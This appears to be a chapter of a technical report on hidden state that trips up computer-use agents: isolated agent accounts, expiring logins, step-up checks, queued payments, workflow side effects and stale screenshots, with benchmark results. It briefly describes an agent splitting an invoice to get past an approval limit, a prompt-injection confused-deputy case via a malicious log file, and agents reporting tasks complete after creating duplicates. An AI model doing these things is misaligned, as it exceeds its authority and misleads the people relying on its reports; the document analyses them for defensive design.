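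In October 2025 Microsoft announced a different arrangement for Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks and types in Windows programs. The agent runs under a separate standard account with its own desktop, so it can work while the user does something else. Windows limits its view of the user's desktop, and its actions are distinguishable from the user's. Because of this separation, Windows may warn at shutdown that "Someone else is still using this PC" when the agent is running, which Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists as a known issue.

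According to the announcement, agents would start with limited permissions. At first, though, turning the feature on gave the agent's account read and write access to Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos, which hold most of what many people keep on a computer. Later preview builds ask for consent by default, and the user can choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent. The choice applies to all six folders, so a user can't use it to share Downloads while keeping Documents private.

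Running an agent under a separate account creates more hidden state. If the agent can't find last year's contract, the contract may not exist, or it may be in a folder that the agent's account can't open. By default, the agent can use programs installed for everyone on the computer, so a program installed only for the user may seem to be missing. The agent also can't access the user's clipboard or open windows, including any unsaved work in them. Each agent has its own permissions, so a task that works with one agent may fail with another on the same computer.

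Microsoft has since added options between these two arrangements. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (Microsoft, 2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer writes a policy on which files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows enforces it. *Process isolation* keeps the agent in the user's environment but restricts what it can reach. *Session isolation* runs the agent under a separate account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Session isolation suits a computer-use agent better, but the first preview supported only non-interactive sessions, which are of little use to an agent that clicks on a desktop. MXC became generally available in October 2026.

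| Arrangement | What it limits | What it hides from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| User's own account | Nothing beyond the user's own rights | Where delegated authority ends |
| User's account with process isolation | Files and network addresses outside the policy | Whatever the policy blocks, and possibly the policy itself |
| Separate account and session | Access to the user's files, desktop and clipboard | The user's current work, unshared files and some programs |

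None of these arrangements limits the agent's role in the accounting program. If the agent signs in to the accounting website with the director's login, the server treats it as the director, even if the agent has its own Windows account. A network policy can allow or block the website, but it doesn't distinguish approving one invoice from approving all of them. To limit what the agent can approve, the company would have to give it a separate account in the accounting program, with its own role and a low approval limit. This is more work, and every application needs its own setup, but it probably matters more than any Windows restriction for an agent that works mostly on websites.

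### Hiding a forbidden button or explaining it

Developers who control the application can decide what an agent sees when it lacks permission. The simplest choice is to remove the controls it isn't allowed to use. This prevents the agent from clicking them, shortens the page, and leaves fewer controls that a malicious document could trick the agent into using. It also protects confidential information, since a button labelled "Approve redundancies" suggests that redundancies are being considered, even when it is greyed out.

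But a button may be missing because the account lacks permission, because someone has already approved the invoice, or because the agent is on the wrong page. An agent that can't tell which will keep searching or try another route to the same result. A greyed-out button with the text "Your approval limit is 5,000 euros" lets the agent distinguish case B from case A before it clicks, so it can tell the user that a manager has to approve the invoice.

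Windows puts a shield icon on some buttons to show that they require administrator rights. In the Date and Time settings, for example, a standard user can change the time zone but not the system time, and the button for changing the time has a shield. But the icon doesn't show whether this user can obtain those rights or what Windows will do after the click.

Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reports that agents using MXC will be able to explain when permissions prevent a task, choose a safe alternative and, where the system supports it, ask the user or an administrator to act. For ordinary work, explaining the restriction seems a better default than hiding the control, unless the control's existence is confidential.

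Explanations can also help an agent get around a restriction. An agent that reads "Your approval limit is 5,000 euros" and is determined to finish could re-enter the 7,200-euro invoice as two invoices of 3,600 euros and approve both. Hiding the limit wouldn't reliably prevent this, since the agent could find it by trial and error. The server has to enforce the rule whatever the page displays, which here includes checking for split invoices.

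## Whose login is active and whether it is still valid

The accounting server must identify which account sent a click before it can check whether that account may approve an invoice. It relies on the authentication context, which consists of the logged-in identity, how strongly the site verified it, and when the login expires. An invoice page may show the account's name, but it rarely shows the expiry time or whether the next click will require a fingerprint.

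Standards and product guides explain these mechanisms in detail, but few experiments test how agents handle them. The most relevant one tests a visible lock screen instead of a login that expires silently.

### How software remembers a login

A web server handles each request separately, so the browser has to identify the user every time. Sites and programs use a few small pieces of data for this:

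- A *session cookie* is a short text that the site gives the browser at login. The browser sends it back with every later request.
- A *session record* on the server links the cookie to an account and usually includes the times of the login and the last activity.
- An *access token* lets a program use a service on the user's behalf, often for an hour or less.
- A *refresh token* lasts longer. The program exchanges it for a new access token when the old one runs out.

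If the server deletes its session record, the cookie stops working, but the page that the browser has already loaded stays on the screen.

*Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, sets out the current rules for US government services. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in July 2025. Its chapter *Session Management* recommends that cookies contain only an opaque string and that scripts on the page can't read them. On a site that follows this advice, an agent that reads the DOM won't find the cookie, and the string wouldn't reveal much anyway. A cookie can have its own expiry date, but the guidelines forbid sites to rely on that date to enforce time limits, so the server decides whether a session is still valid.

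Sites use two kinds of time limit. An overall limit ends the session a fixed time after login, and an inactivity limit ends it after a period without use. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets stricter limits for more sensitive services:

| Level | Confidence in the user's identity | Overall limit | Inactivity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 30 days | Optional |
| 2 | High, with two factors | 24 hours | 1 hour |
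| 3 | Very high, with a protected cryptographic key | 12 hours | 15 minutes |

The 12-hour limit is mandatory and the other figures are recommendations. Private companies can choose their own limits, which an agent generally can't see.

An inactivity limit can log an agent out while it is still working. An agent that spends 20 minutes comparing invoices with a spreadsheet sends no requests to the accounting site during that time. Taking screenshots of the open invoice doesn't reset the timer, because it sends nothing to the server. A site may warn the user before it ends the session, but NIST doesn't require this, and the agent could miss the warning while it works in another window.

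Many companies also use a central login service for all their applications. The login service and each application keep separate sessions, which end independently. When the accounting session expires, clicking "Log in" may restore it immediately if the login service's session is still active. If both sessions have expired, the user may need to enter a password and a code. The invoice page looks the same in both situations.

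### Case C, second by second

In case C, the invoice looks normal but the login has expired. Suppose the finance director logged in at 09:00 and the site ends every login after eight hours.

| Time | What happens | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| 16:59:50 | The browser loads the invoice | Nothing yet |
| 17:00:00 | The access and refresh tokens expire, and the server sends no notice | Nothing yet |
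| 17:00:05 | The agent takes a screenshot | The invoice and the Approve button |
| 17:00:13 | The agent clicks, and the browser sends the request with the expired token | The same page |
| 17:00:14 | The server refuses the request with error 401, "Unauthorized" | Whatever the page does with the error |

What the agent sees next depends on how the programmers handled error 401.

The simplest page does not display the 401 error, so the next screenshot looks the same as the last one, and clicking again produces another 401. A better page displays "Your session has expired", so the agent knows to log in again.

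Other sites redirect the browser to a login page. The agent knows it has to log in but may not realize that the approval failed. After the login, the site may open its home page or return to the invoice without resubmitting the approval. An agent that thinks the login page appeared after a successful approval will move on to the next invoice.

A page can also queue the request, wait for a new login and send it again. An agent that logs in and clicks Approve again may then submit the request twice. The duplicate does no harm if the server recognizes that the invoice is already approved, but a duplicate payment request could send the money twice.

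If the agent had taken its screenshot at 16:59:58, the screenshot would have been out of date by the time the agent clicked. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Atomicity for Agents*, using one-time passwords that expire while the agent is thinking.

### The right actions in the wrong account

A live session may belong to the wrong account. Suppose a bookkeeper uses one accounting program for two companies, North and South. She asks an agent to update the bank details that North has on file for a supplier, Meyer. The program opens with South selected because she last worked in South's account, and South also buys from Meyer. The agent finds Meyer, enters the new details and gets a confirmation, but the change is saved in South's records and North's still have the old details.

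No step in this sequence fails. The login is valid, the bookkeeper's role permits the change, and the supplier's page still shows the new bank details on a second look. But North will send its next payment to the old account.

If the page clearly displays "South" at the top, the agent has misread or ignored the screen. If the name appears only in a closed menu, the agent can't tell from the screen which company's account is active. Even a visible name can be out of date, because tabs in the same browser profile usually share cookies, so switching accounts in one tab can switch the account for all of them. An older tab may still display "North" when the next click in it will act on South's account.

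Chen and colleagues distinguish where a failure becomes visible from where its cause arose, and in their account sessions are attached to an agent at deployment, before it starts working. Wrong-account errors often follow this pattern. The harm occurs when the agent saves the bank details, but the cause is the account someone selected earlier, so making the agent better at finding and clicking buttons won't help.

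Connecting more accounts to one agent makes the choice of account more important. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced in August that users could connect several Google accounts and use them in the same conversation. This is useful for comparing a work calendar with a personal one, but a request to "email Anna the contract" no longer determines which address to send from.

A user who keeps work and personal logins in separate browser profiles is less likely to mix them up. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026), the release notes for its web browser, reports that since March each ChatGPT account has had its own profile, with its own cookies and history. Separate profiles don't help the bookkeeper, who reaches both companies with one work login.

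### When a valid login isn't enough

Some actions require a more recent or stronger login than the one that opened the page. For example, a bank may show last month's payments to anyone with a live session but require a fingerprint before it sends money. This is called step-up authentication.

Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, describe a standard way to do this, also known as RFC 9470. It works as follows:

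1. A program sends a request with its access token.
2. The server decides that the user's login was too old or too weak. It returns error 401 with the code "insufficient_user_authentication" and the conditions for a new login.
3. The program sends the user to the login service with those conditions.
4. The user logs in again, and the login service issues a new token.
5. The program repeats the original request with the new token.

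The conditions can include *max_age*, the maximum number of seconds allowed since the user last actively logged in, and *acr_values*, a list of acceptable kinds of verification. In one of the standard's examples, *max_age* is five seconds.

An agent often can't predict when it will be asked to log in again. Bertocci and Campbell give the example of a shop that requires stronger verification for purchases above a threshold the shop calculates itself. Two Buy buttons may look the same, but one leads directly to an order and the other to a new login. Programs aren't supposed to inspect an access token to find out how the user logged in, so the agent's software may also have to attempt the purchase to find out whether a new login is required.

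Renewing a token changes its expiry time but not the recorded login time. In the standard's example, a login service issues a token two seconds after the user logs in, and the token lasts 2,800 seconds, or about 47 minutes. If the program keeps renewing it, an agent could work all day with a valid token and still fail at the payment page because the user's login that morning is too old.

The required check also varies by level. After the one-hour inactivity limit at level 2, NIST lets a site accept a password or a biometric check together with the existing session secret, provided the overall limit hasn't passed. At level 3, the user must repeat the full login. An agent that keeps entering a correct password when the site requires a hardware key won't be able to log in and may lock the account.

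Step-up checks often need a person, which makes them inconvenient for an agent but also useful. OpenAI uses a similar check for purchases by dots, its personal agents. According to OpenAI's release notes, *Note de lansare* (2026), ChatGPT Wallet shows the user the merchant, items, total and card, then requires approval by a biometric method such as Face ID. OpenAI also warns that this approval doesn't confirm the order, so the user should check for the merchant's confirmation.

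### Codes and form tokens

A one-time code can become invalid without any visible change to the login page. Suppose an agent requests a code by email, then requests another because the first is slow to arrive. Many sites cancel the first code when they send the second. If the first email then arrives and the agent enters that code, the site rejects it even though the agent typed it correctly.

Forms can contain another temporary value, a token that protects against cross-site request forgery. In this attack, a malicious website makes the user's browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in. The browser may attach the session cookie automatically, so the request looks genuine. To prevent this, NIST requires submitted data to include a session identifier that the server checks. Sites commonly put such a token in a hidden form field.

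A form's token can be invalid even when the user's session is valid. For example, an agent fills in a long supplier form, the session expires, and the agent logs in again in a second tab. When it returns to the first tab, the completed form still looks ready to submit, but the server rejects the submission because the form's token belongs to the old session. Logging in again won't fix this. Reloading the page will get a new token but may erase everything the agent entered.

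An agent that reads the DOM may find the hidden token. It still can't tell from the token whether the server will accept it.

### Agents facing a locked screen

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how ordinary disturbances affect computer-use agents. The researchers applied nine disturbances, including pop-ups, accidental clicks and a lost network connection, to each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, for 3,321 disturbed tasks in total. For the identity check, they locked the screen before the task began. The agents worked from screenshots and did not know the password.

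| Agent | Tasks completed normally | Tasks completed with the lock screen |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.21% | 10.48% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.38% | 9.42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 10.99% | 6.63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 7.81% |
| GPT-4o | 5.38% | 3.25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.23% | 2.54% |
| AgentHijack-Agent | 27.80% | 20.15% |

The lock screen more than halved the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best existing agent in the test. Only pop-ups lowered it further, to 10.28%. In the run the paper illustrates, the agent kept acting at a password prompt even though it didn't have the password.

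The remaining successes are surprising, since an agent can't do much without getting past the lock screen. One likely explanation is that OSWorld includes about 30 deliberately impossible tasks, roughly 8% of the total, which a locked-out agent could pass by giving up. This might also explain why Gemini's score barely changed.

Sun and colleagues' own system, AgentHijack-Agent, did much better because it adds a second model, the "onlooker". Before the task starts, the onlooker compares the screen with a collection of known errors. If it finds a match, it requests that the environment be set up again, and the agent then works in the repaired environment. The 20.15% therefore reflects detecting the problem and getting help rather than logging in. Asking for help is the right response for an agent without the password.

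These results are a poor guide to the best current agents, which complete most short desktop tasks. They also don't measure silent expiry. A lock screen fills the screenshot and shows why the agent's clicks have no effect, so it is easier to recognize than case C, where the invoice looks normal. But case C may be easier to recover from, because the agent or the user can often log in again, whereas the agent in this test had no way to unlock the screen on its own.

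### How agent products handle logins

Some products hand control to the user at login. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes a since-retired agent that paused at a login page so that the user could take over its browser. The agent took no screenshots while the user had control, which protected passwords but also meant it couldn't see which account the user chose or whether the user changed anything else. OpenAI warned that the agent might be unable to resume the task and might have to ask the user again.

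OpenAI's newer product, ChatGPT Work, runs a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this browser couldn't log in to websites at launch, and a task stopped when a site required a login. Since August 25, 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers can enter their username and password in a secure form hidden from the model, and the browser may stay logged in to the site for future tasks.

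The login stays in the remote browser. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* notes that this browser is separate from the tabs, cookies and passwords on the user's computer. So a user can be logged in to the accounting site on a laptop while the agent is logged out of it or logged in under another account. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* explains that the user can log the agent out by clearing the remote browser's data for that site or for all sites.

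Logged-out browsing avoids most of these problems. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a mode in which the agent doesn't use existing cookies and can't enter the user's accounts without specific approval. This works well for comparing public prices but is useless for approving an invoice. The results can also be misleading when a site shows different information to logged-in customers. For example, an agent might report a supplier's list price when the company has negotiated a discount.

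Claude can use logins stored in the password manager 1Password. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* explains that when Claude reaches a login page, 1Password shows the user which login it has requested. The user approves that login, chooses another or refuses, and confirms the choice with biometrics. 1Password then fills in the login without showing Claude the password or one-time code.

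Claude learns which login it used, so it is more likely to notice the wrong account than an agent that resumes after a handover. If the user has saved several logins for a site, 1Password suggests one and lets the user pick another, though a hurried user may approve the wrong one. Sites that rely on "Sign in with Google" and similar buttons may not work.

Claude's access to the login stored in the password manager ends with the task, but the website's own session may continue until it expires or someone logs out.

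### Why longer logins help and hurt

Keeping an agent logged in makes it more reliable. Suppose a job takes four hours and the site ends every login after one hour, so the agent has to log in again three times. If each new login has a 5% chance of making the job fail, the agent gets through all three about 86% of the time (0.95³). A login that lasts the whole day removes this source of failure. Staying logged in matters even more for an agent that works overnight, because one login prompt can stop it until the user wakes up.

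But a live login also lets the agent's mistakes take effect. An agent that misunderstands an instruction while logged in may delete a supplier or send a payment, whereas a logged-out agent would reach a login page.

The same applies when an attacker turns the agent into a confused deputy. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), which studies agents on supercomputers, gives the example of an agent diagnosing a failed job in project A. Malicious text in a log file leads it to read the files of project B, which the user is also allowed to open. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, and the system's records may show only permitted activity. An office agent with live sessions for email, banking and accounting is exposed in the same way, and each additional session adds an account that an attacker could misuse.

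A long session is also more useful to a thief. As Notebookcheck points out, a stolen session cookie can open an account without the password or second factor. Newer methods can tie a session to a secret key on one device, which makes a stolen cookie much less useful elsewhere. These methods don't stop a hijacked agent, though, because it uses the correct device and the genuine session.

Using long sessions for routine work and requiring fresh verification for actions that are hard to undo is a better compromise than shortening every login, which would make agents safer but much less useful. Bertocci and Campbell note that a program can keep its ordinary token for routine requests and use a stronger, shorter-lived one where the server requires it. An agent could then prepare 20 payments overnight and leave them for the finance director to check and authorize in the morning.

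## Background work the screen does not show

Suppose the finance director authorizes the 20 payments in the morning, and the accounting program lists them all as "Sent". The program may already have passed them to the bank, or it may be holding them in a queue that it empties every half hour. The list looks the same either way, but clicking Cancel stops a payment only while it is still in the queue.

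A payment in that queue is a pending event, a change that is already under way but does not yet show on the screen. It counts as hidden state because it exists when the agent takes its screenshot, unlike a change that begins afterwards. Pending events usually resolve themselves, unlike missing permissions and expired logins. The screen often updates if the agent waits long enough, but the agent rarely knows how long that will take.

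### Where unfinished work comes from

Many web pages display a change as soon as the user makes it, without waiting for the server to accept it. Programmers call this an optimistic update. It makes the page feel fast, and the server usually accepts the change. When an agent clicks Approve on an invoice, such a page changes the status to "Approved" and sends the request in the background. If the server rejects the request two seconds later, the page changes the status back. An agent that takes its next screenshot after half a second sees "Approved" and may have opened another invoice before the status reverts.

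Confirmation can also come too early. The standard web status code 202, "Accepted", means that the server has received a request but hasn't finished processing it, and a poorly designed page may display this as "Done". The agent instructions in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) warn that even an ordinary success code doesn't prove that the server saved every requested field.

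Programs that work offline store changes on the device and upload them later. An agent might update a price list in a shared folder, see the new version on its screen and email a colleague to use it, while the colleague's computer still has the old prices.

Suppose a scheduled job in the accounting program pays all approved invoices at 17:00, and the agent corrects a supplier's bank details at 16:58. If the job has already copied the old details into its payment file, the money will go to the old account. The supplier's page shows the new details either way.

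A file lock is a sign that another program hasn't finished with the file. A backup program or a colleague's open copy may lock a spreadsheet so that nobody else can change it. The agent can often still open the file and type in it, but saving fails. The lock disappears when the other program finishes, so it makes sense to try again later.

Finally, a business rule can make a change in one record trigger changes in others. Approving an invoice might reduce a department's remaining budget, email the supplier and add a payment to the 17:00 job. The invoice page may show none of this.

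### How a second click pays twice

An agent can pay a supplier twice even if it checks before clicking again:

1. The agent clicks Pay, and the browser sends the request.
2. The server puts the payment in a queue, but its reply doesn't reach the browser in time, so the page displays an error.
3. The agent opens the list of payments and finds no new entry, because the server hasn't processed the queue yet.
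4. The agent clicks Pay again.
5. The server processes both requests.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) warns against confusing "no response" with "no effect". The agent in this example avoided that mistake, but it checked too early.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often this happens. The study gave nine recent models jobs such as charging customers, sending emails and opening support tickets in simulated services, then made some requests fail. The models used tools, which are functions that a model calls directly, instead of a screen. These are the results for the six most capable models:

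| What happened to the request | What the agent received | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success message | 74% |

The first two rows begin with identical timeouts. In the first, the models nearly always checked, found the completed action and stopped. In the second, they found nothing when they checked, so they usually tried again. GPT-6 Astra did best there, with duplicates in 25% of runs, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 13% to 42% for Astra. In the third row, the agent had no reason to suspect a problem.

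In all 123 delayed-request runs where the agent waited at least a minute before repeating the request, it still created a duplicate. Almost all of these runs involved listings that lag behind the service. Suppose an agent sends an email, gets a timeout after 10 seconds, waits for the Sent folder's documented lag of two minutes and searches the folder at 130 seconds. The email leaves at 90 seconds but doesn't appear in the search until 210 seconds, so the agent finds nothing and sends it again.

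Li proves that no amount of checking solves this unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. When a request has been lost, the agent can complete the job only by sending it again. An agent that always does so within some time T will also retry when the request isn't lost but takes longer than T plus the lag of the listing, because everything it sees up to the retry is the same in both cases. The retry then creates a duplicate.

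Waiting works well if a service guarantees a short limit on the delay. With the 90-second delay, a program that waited two minutes, plus the listing's lag, before checking whether to repeat a request completed the job exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs. A service can avoid the problem by accepting a unique key with each request, which lets it recognize a repeat.

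An unreliable check can lead to more duplicates than no check at all. When the service offered a listing but no key, the most capable models created duplicates in about 30% of the runs where a request appeared to fail but had taken effect or would do so later. When there was no way to check, the rate was 13%, because the models usually asked a human operator, who could look up the true outcome.

Across the whole study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something. Computer-use agents may do worse than these agents, because a tool returns an explicit timeout, while a web page may stay unchanged, which could lead the agent to click again.

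### Two workflows and a missing laptop

While duplicates come from the agent's own requests, business rules can change records that the agent never meant to touch. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li et al., 2026) tested this in ServiceNow, a platform that organizations use to manage IT support, equipment and user accounts. The test system contained mock data, more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. A business rule typically makes one immediate change, such as filling in a field, while a workflow can run many steps across several parts of the database.

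The agents acted through a set of 108 tools and did not see ServiceNow's screens. They received a short response after each action, so the success message takes the place of the identical screen in this experiment. A web page that displays only "Asset assigned" would hide the same changes.

The main example uses two workflows:

- When someone assigns an asset to a user who then has more than three, the first workflow lowers that user's clearance by one level.
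- When a user's clearance changes, the second workflow removes any assets that require a higher clearance than the user now has.

Suppose user X has clearance 3 and holds laptops A, B and C, which require clearance 1, 2 and 3. The agent has to assign two more, D and E, which both require clearance 3.

| Event | What the agent receives | What changes in the database |
|---|---|---|
| The agent assigns D | Success | X has four laptops |
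| The first workflow runs | Nothing | X's clearance falls to 2 |
| The second workflow runs | Nothing | X loses C and D |
| The agent assigns E | Success | X has A, B and E, but E requires clearance 3 |

The agent reports that X now has five laptops. X actually has three, including one that X isn't cleared to use.

Just before the agent assigns E, the success message from assigning D does not show whether assigning E will cause a problem. The agent would have received the same message if X had started with only laptop A, and assigning E would then have been fine. The workflows may finish within seconds, but their changes stay hidden until the agent looks up X's record again. An agent that knew both workflows and had counted X's laptops could have predicted the problem.

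### What showing the changes achieved

*World of Workflows* has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, an agent carries out a job that takes about 13 actions. In another 50, a model reads a record of earlier actions and has to identify which rule they broke and which action was responsible. The remaining 134 tasks are split evenly between predicting database changes from actions and predicting actions from database changes.

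Gupta and colleagues compared giving the agent only the tool's response with also giving it an audit log of the resulting database changes. The log lists the table, column, old value and new value for each change. These logs can be long even though the researchers removed technical system tables. One sample log lists 88 changes in four tables.

The results for the 50 jobs were:

| Model | Completed: response only | Completed: with log | Completed without breaking a rule: response only | Completed without breaking a rule: with log |
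|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

The paper's headline result is that models with the log completed up to seven times as many jobs without breaking a rule, but the starting numbers were tiny. GPT-5.1 went from one job out of 50 to seven, and Sonnet 4.5 from two to 15, which is slightly more than seven times. Raw completion, which ignores rule violations, never doubled. The 50 jobs are also variations on only ten templates, so a model that learns to handle one template can complete several more jobs.

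Across all four models, the log raised the number of jobs completed without breaking a rule from 10 to 37 out of 200 attempts. The number completed while breaking a rule hardly fell, from 49 to 47, so more than half of the completed jobs still broke a rule.

Even with the log, agents lost track of users and assets that changed many times and failed to follow chains in which one workflow set off another. They sometimes considered a step done after a workflow had undone it, and they generally didn't try to reverse violations. None of the models recognized the jobs that the rules made impossible, although the instructions told them to report such cases.

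The log also helped on tasks about finding a broken rule, where GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 42%. In a separate test on records with a single violation, the four models found 70% to 80% of the violations with the log, but they struggled when several rules interacted. The records with interacting rules averaged 109,000 tokens, about twice as long as those with one violation, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that the length was part of the problem.

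The models were also poor at predicting changes they couldn't see. Each prediction's score was the number of correct changes divided by the number of changes that appeared in either the prediction or the real log. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 18% to 22%.

These results show that hidden workflows can make an agent fail, but not how often this happens in an ordinary office. Experts designed the jobs to make agents fail, and the agents had to follow the steps in a prescribed order even when a shortcut would have avoided the problem. The models date from late 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

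### Replies that arrive while the agent works

The ServiceNow workflows responded to the agent's own actions, but other people also change things while an agent works. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a taxi service. As in *World of Workflows*, the agents used tools.

The simulation's clock keeps running while the model computes its next step. Each scenario has a schedule of events, some at fixed times and others after a delay, such as a friend's reply one minute after the agent's message. When an event occurs, the app changes immediately. If the notification settings cover the event, a notification joins a queue, and the agent receives everything in the queue before its next step. Otherwise, the agent has to open the app to see the change.

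In one scenario, the user wants to forward a streaming password to their father as soon as their mother sends it. The agent asked the mother for it by chat, so it searches the chat app for her reply, but she sends the password by email. When a notification of the email appears, the agent should stop searching and open it. Without the notification, the agent could keep rereading the same chat.

Gaia2 has three notification levels:

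| Level | What the agent hears about |
|---|---|
| Low | Messages from the user only |
| Medium | Also emails, chats, invitations and cancellations from other people, changes to orders, and cancelled or completed taxi rides |
| High | Also events unrelated to the agent's actions, such as new products, discount codes and flats for rent |

Gaia2's main tests used the medium notification level. Froger and colleagues did not compare scores across the three levels, so their results don't show how much notifications help.

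Two groups of scenarios matter most here. In the *adaptability* group, the agent's earlier work causes something to change. For example, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend, who then suggests another time. In the *time* group, the agent has to act at the right moment, for example by ordering a taxi if no colleague has replied after three minutes. Its action must come no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

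| Model | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 38.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.5% | 7.3% |

More reasoning helped GPT-5 adapt to changes but made it miss deadlines. When the researchers stopped the clock while the models were thinking, the success rate on the time scenarios rose from 0% to 34.4% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and from 8.1% to 26.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Slow thinking was therefore a major cause of failure, but both models still failed most of these scenarios with the clock stopped.

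Late delivery of events probably does not explain the rest. *SCLATE* (2026) reran 50 of the adaptability and time scenarios, and every event arrived within about two seconds of its scheduled time.

These scores are old. Meta published a first version of the benchmark in *ARE* (2025), and in June 2026 the newest entries on its *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still dated from September 2025, the month that paper came out. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) tested newer models on the adaptability scenarios but not the time ones. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 75.6% of the English scenarios and GPT-5.4 solved 58.8%. These figures count a scenario as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so they are higher than single-attempt scores like those in the table. Newer models have probably improved at adapting, but these results don't show by how much, or whether the models now meet deadlines.

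### Should agents see every change?

Despite the gains in *World of Workflows*, giving every agent a full log of database changes requires broader access rights and adds delay and distraction.

Gupta and colleagues note that reading audit logs often requires elevated access. The agent can learn from the log that user X poses a problem only if the log includes X's clearance, and a complete log would include everyone's. An agent with limited access to the accounting program would need broad rights to read other people's records, which would defeat much of the purpose of limiting its access. The company could restrict the log to records the agent is already allowed to open, but a workflow's side effects often occur in other records.

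A log also lists changes only after they happen. It can show that X has lost a laptop, but a payment waiting for the 17:00 job won't appear as paid until the job runs. To account for pending events, an agent also has to see the queue or the schedule. Collecting and reading the log takes time, and doing so made tasks in *World of Workflows* more expensive for every model. The average cost rose from $0.14 to $0.41 for GPT-5.1 and from $1.79 to $3.60 for Sonnet 4.5.

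Distraction is harder to measure. Froger and colleagues added random tool failures and irrelevant events, such as spam emails, to some Gaia2 scenarios. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2% without this noise, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% with a medium amount and 8.1% with a lot. A few irrelevant events seem harmless. But because the test combined them with tool failures, we can't tell how much of the drop at higher noise levels came from distraction.

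More messages also create more chances to misread their order. *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage several jobs at once, includes cases where an old result arrives after a newer change has taken effect. An agent that trusts whichever message arrived last would undo valid work, so each message needs a timestamp or version number.

A more targeted approach is to tell the agent about the work it started. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding agent that hands long jobs, such as running tests, to a background manager. The agent gets a tracking number, can check the job's status, and receives a notice when the job ends. An accounting program could do the same by displaying "Payment 4417: queued" after a click on Pay. The agent would then know not to click again, and the program wouldn't have to reveal anyone else's records.

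Tracking numbers don't reveal side effects like X's lost clearance, but an agent could look for them by reading the rules before it acts. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) describes an agent that looks up the rules and records relevant to a proposed action in a live ServiceNow system, using up to 15 tool calls, and predicts what the action will change. Such an agent could find both clearance workflows before it assigned laptop D. But it needs permission to read the system's configuration, which an ordinary employee's account may not have.

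For most office work, the best default is probably a visible status for each of the agent's own requests, plus notifications about the records it has used in the current task. This would have warned the agent about X's clearance if its account could read that field. Full logs make more sense in a test system, where developers can use mock data and look for side effects before the agent works with real records.

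## Changes between the screenshot and the click

A change can also begin after the agent takes its screenshot, so even a screenshot that showed everything the agent needed can be out of date by the time it clicks. Suppose the agent captures the invoice at 10:00:00, when it shows 7,200 euros, and the model starts to work out the next step. At 10:00:03 a colleague corrects the amount to 9,200 euros, and the page updates immediately. At 10:00:06 the agent, still relying on the earlier screenshot, clicks Approve, and the server approves 9,200 euros.

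The time between taking the screenshot and carrying out the action chosen from it is the observation-to-action gap. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a benchmark of games that keep running while the model thinks, uses the name "action age" for this gap and separates it from response latency. If the agent observes at time tₒ, receives the model's answer at tᵣ and acts at tₐ, then

response latency = tᵣ − tₒ

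action age = tₐ − tₒ.

The agent's program doesn't always carry out a model's answer immediately. If a model plans three clicks at once, for example, the third has to wait for the first two.

### An old bug in file systems

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or TOCTOU. A program checks a fact and later acts as if the fact still held. Jiang and colleagues describe its origin in Unix-style file systems, where a typical case goes as follows:

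1. A program with administrator rights has to write to a file for an ordinary user.
2. It looks up the file by name and confirms that the user may write to it.
3. Before the program opens the file, the user makes the name point to a protected system file.
4. The program opens the name again and overwrites the protected file.

The check was correct, but a file name can later refer to a different file. Programmers have two main remedies. A program can open the file first and work only through that open connection, which keeps referring to the same file even if someone reassigns the name. Or it can use a system call that checks and acts in one step, which leaves no time for a change in between.

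Like a file name, a point on the screen can come to refer to something different before an agent acts on it. Browsers have no general way for the agent to freeze a page while it chooses an action.

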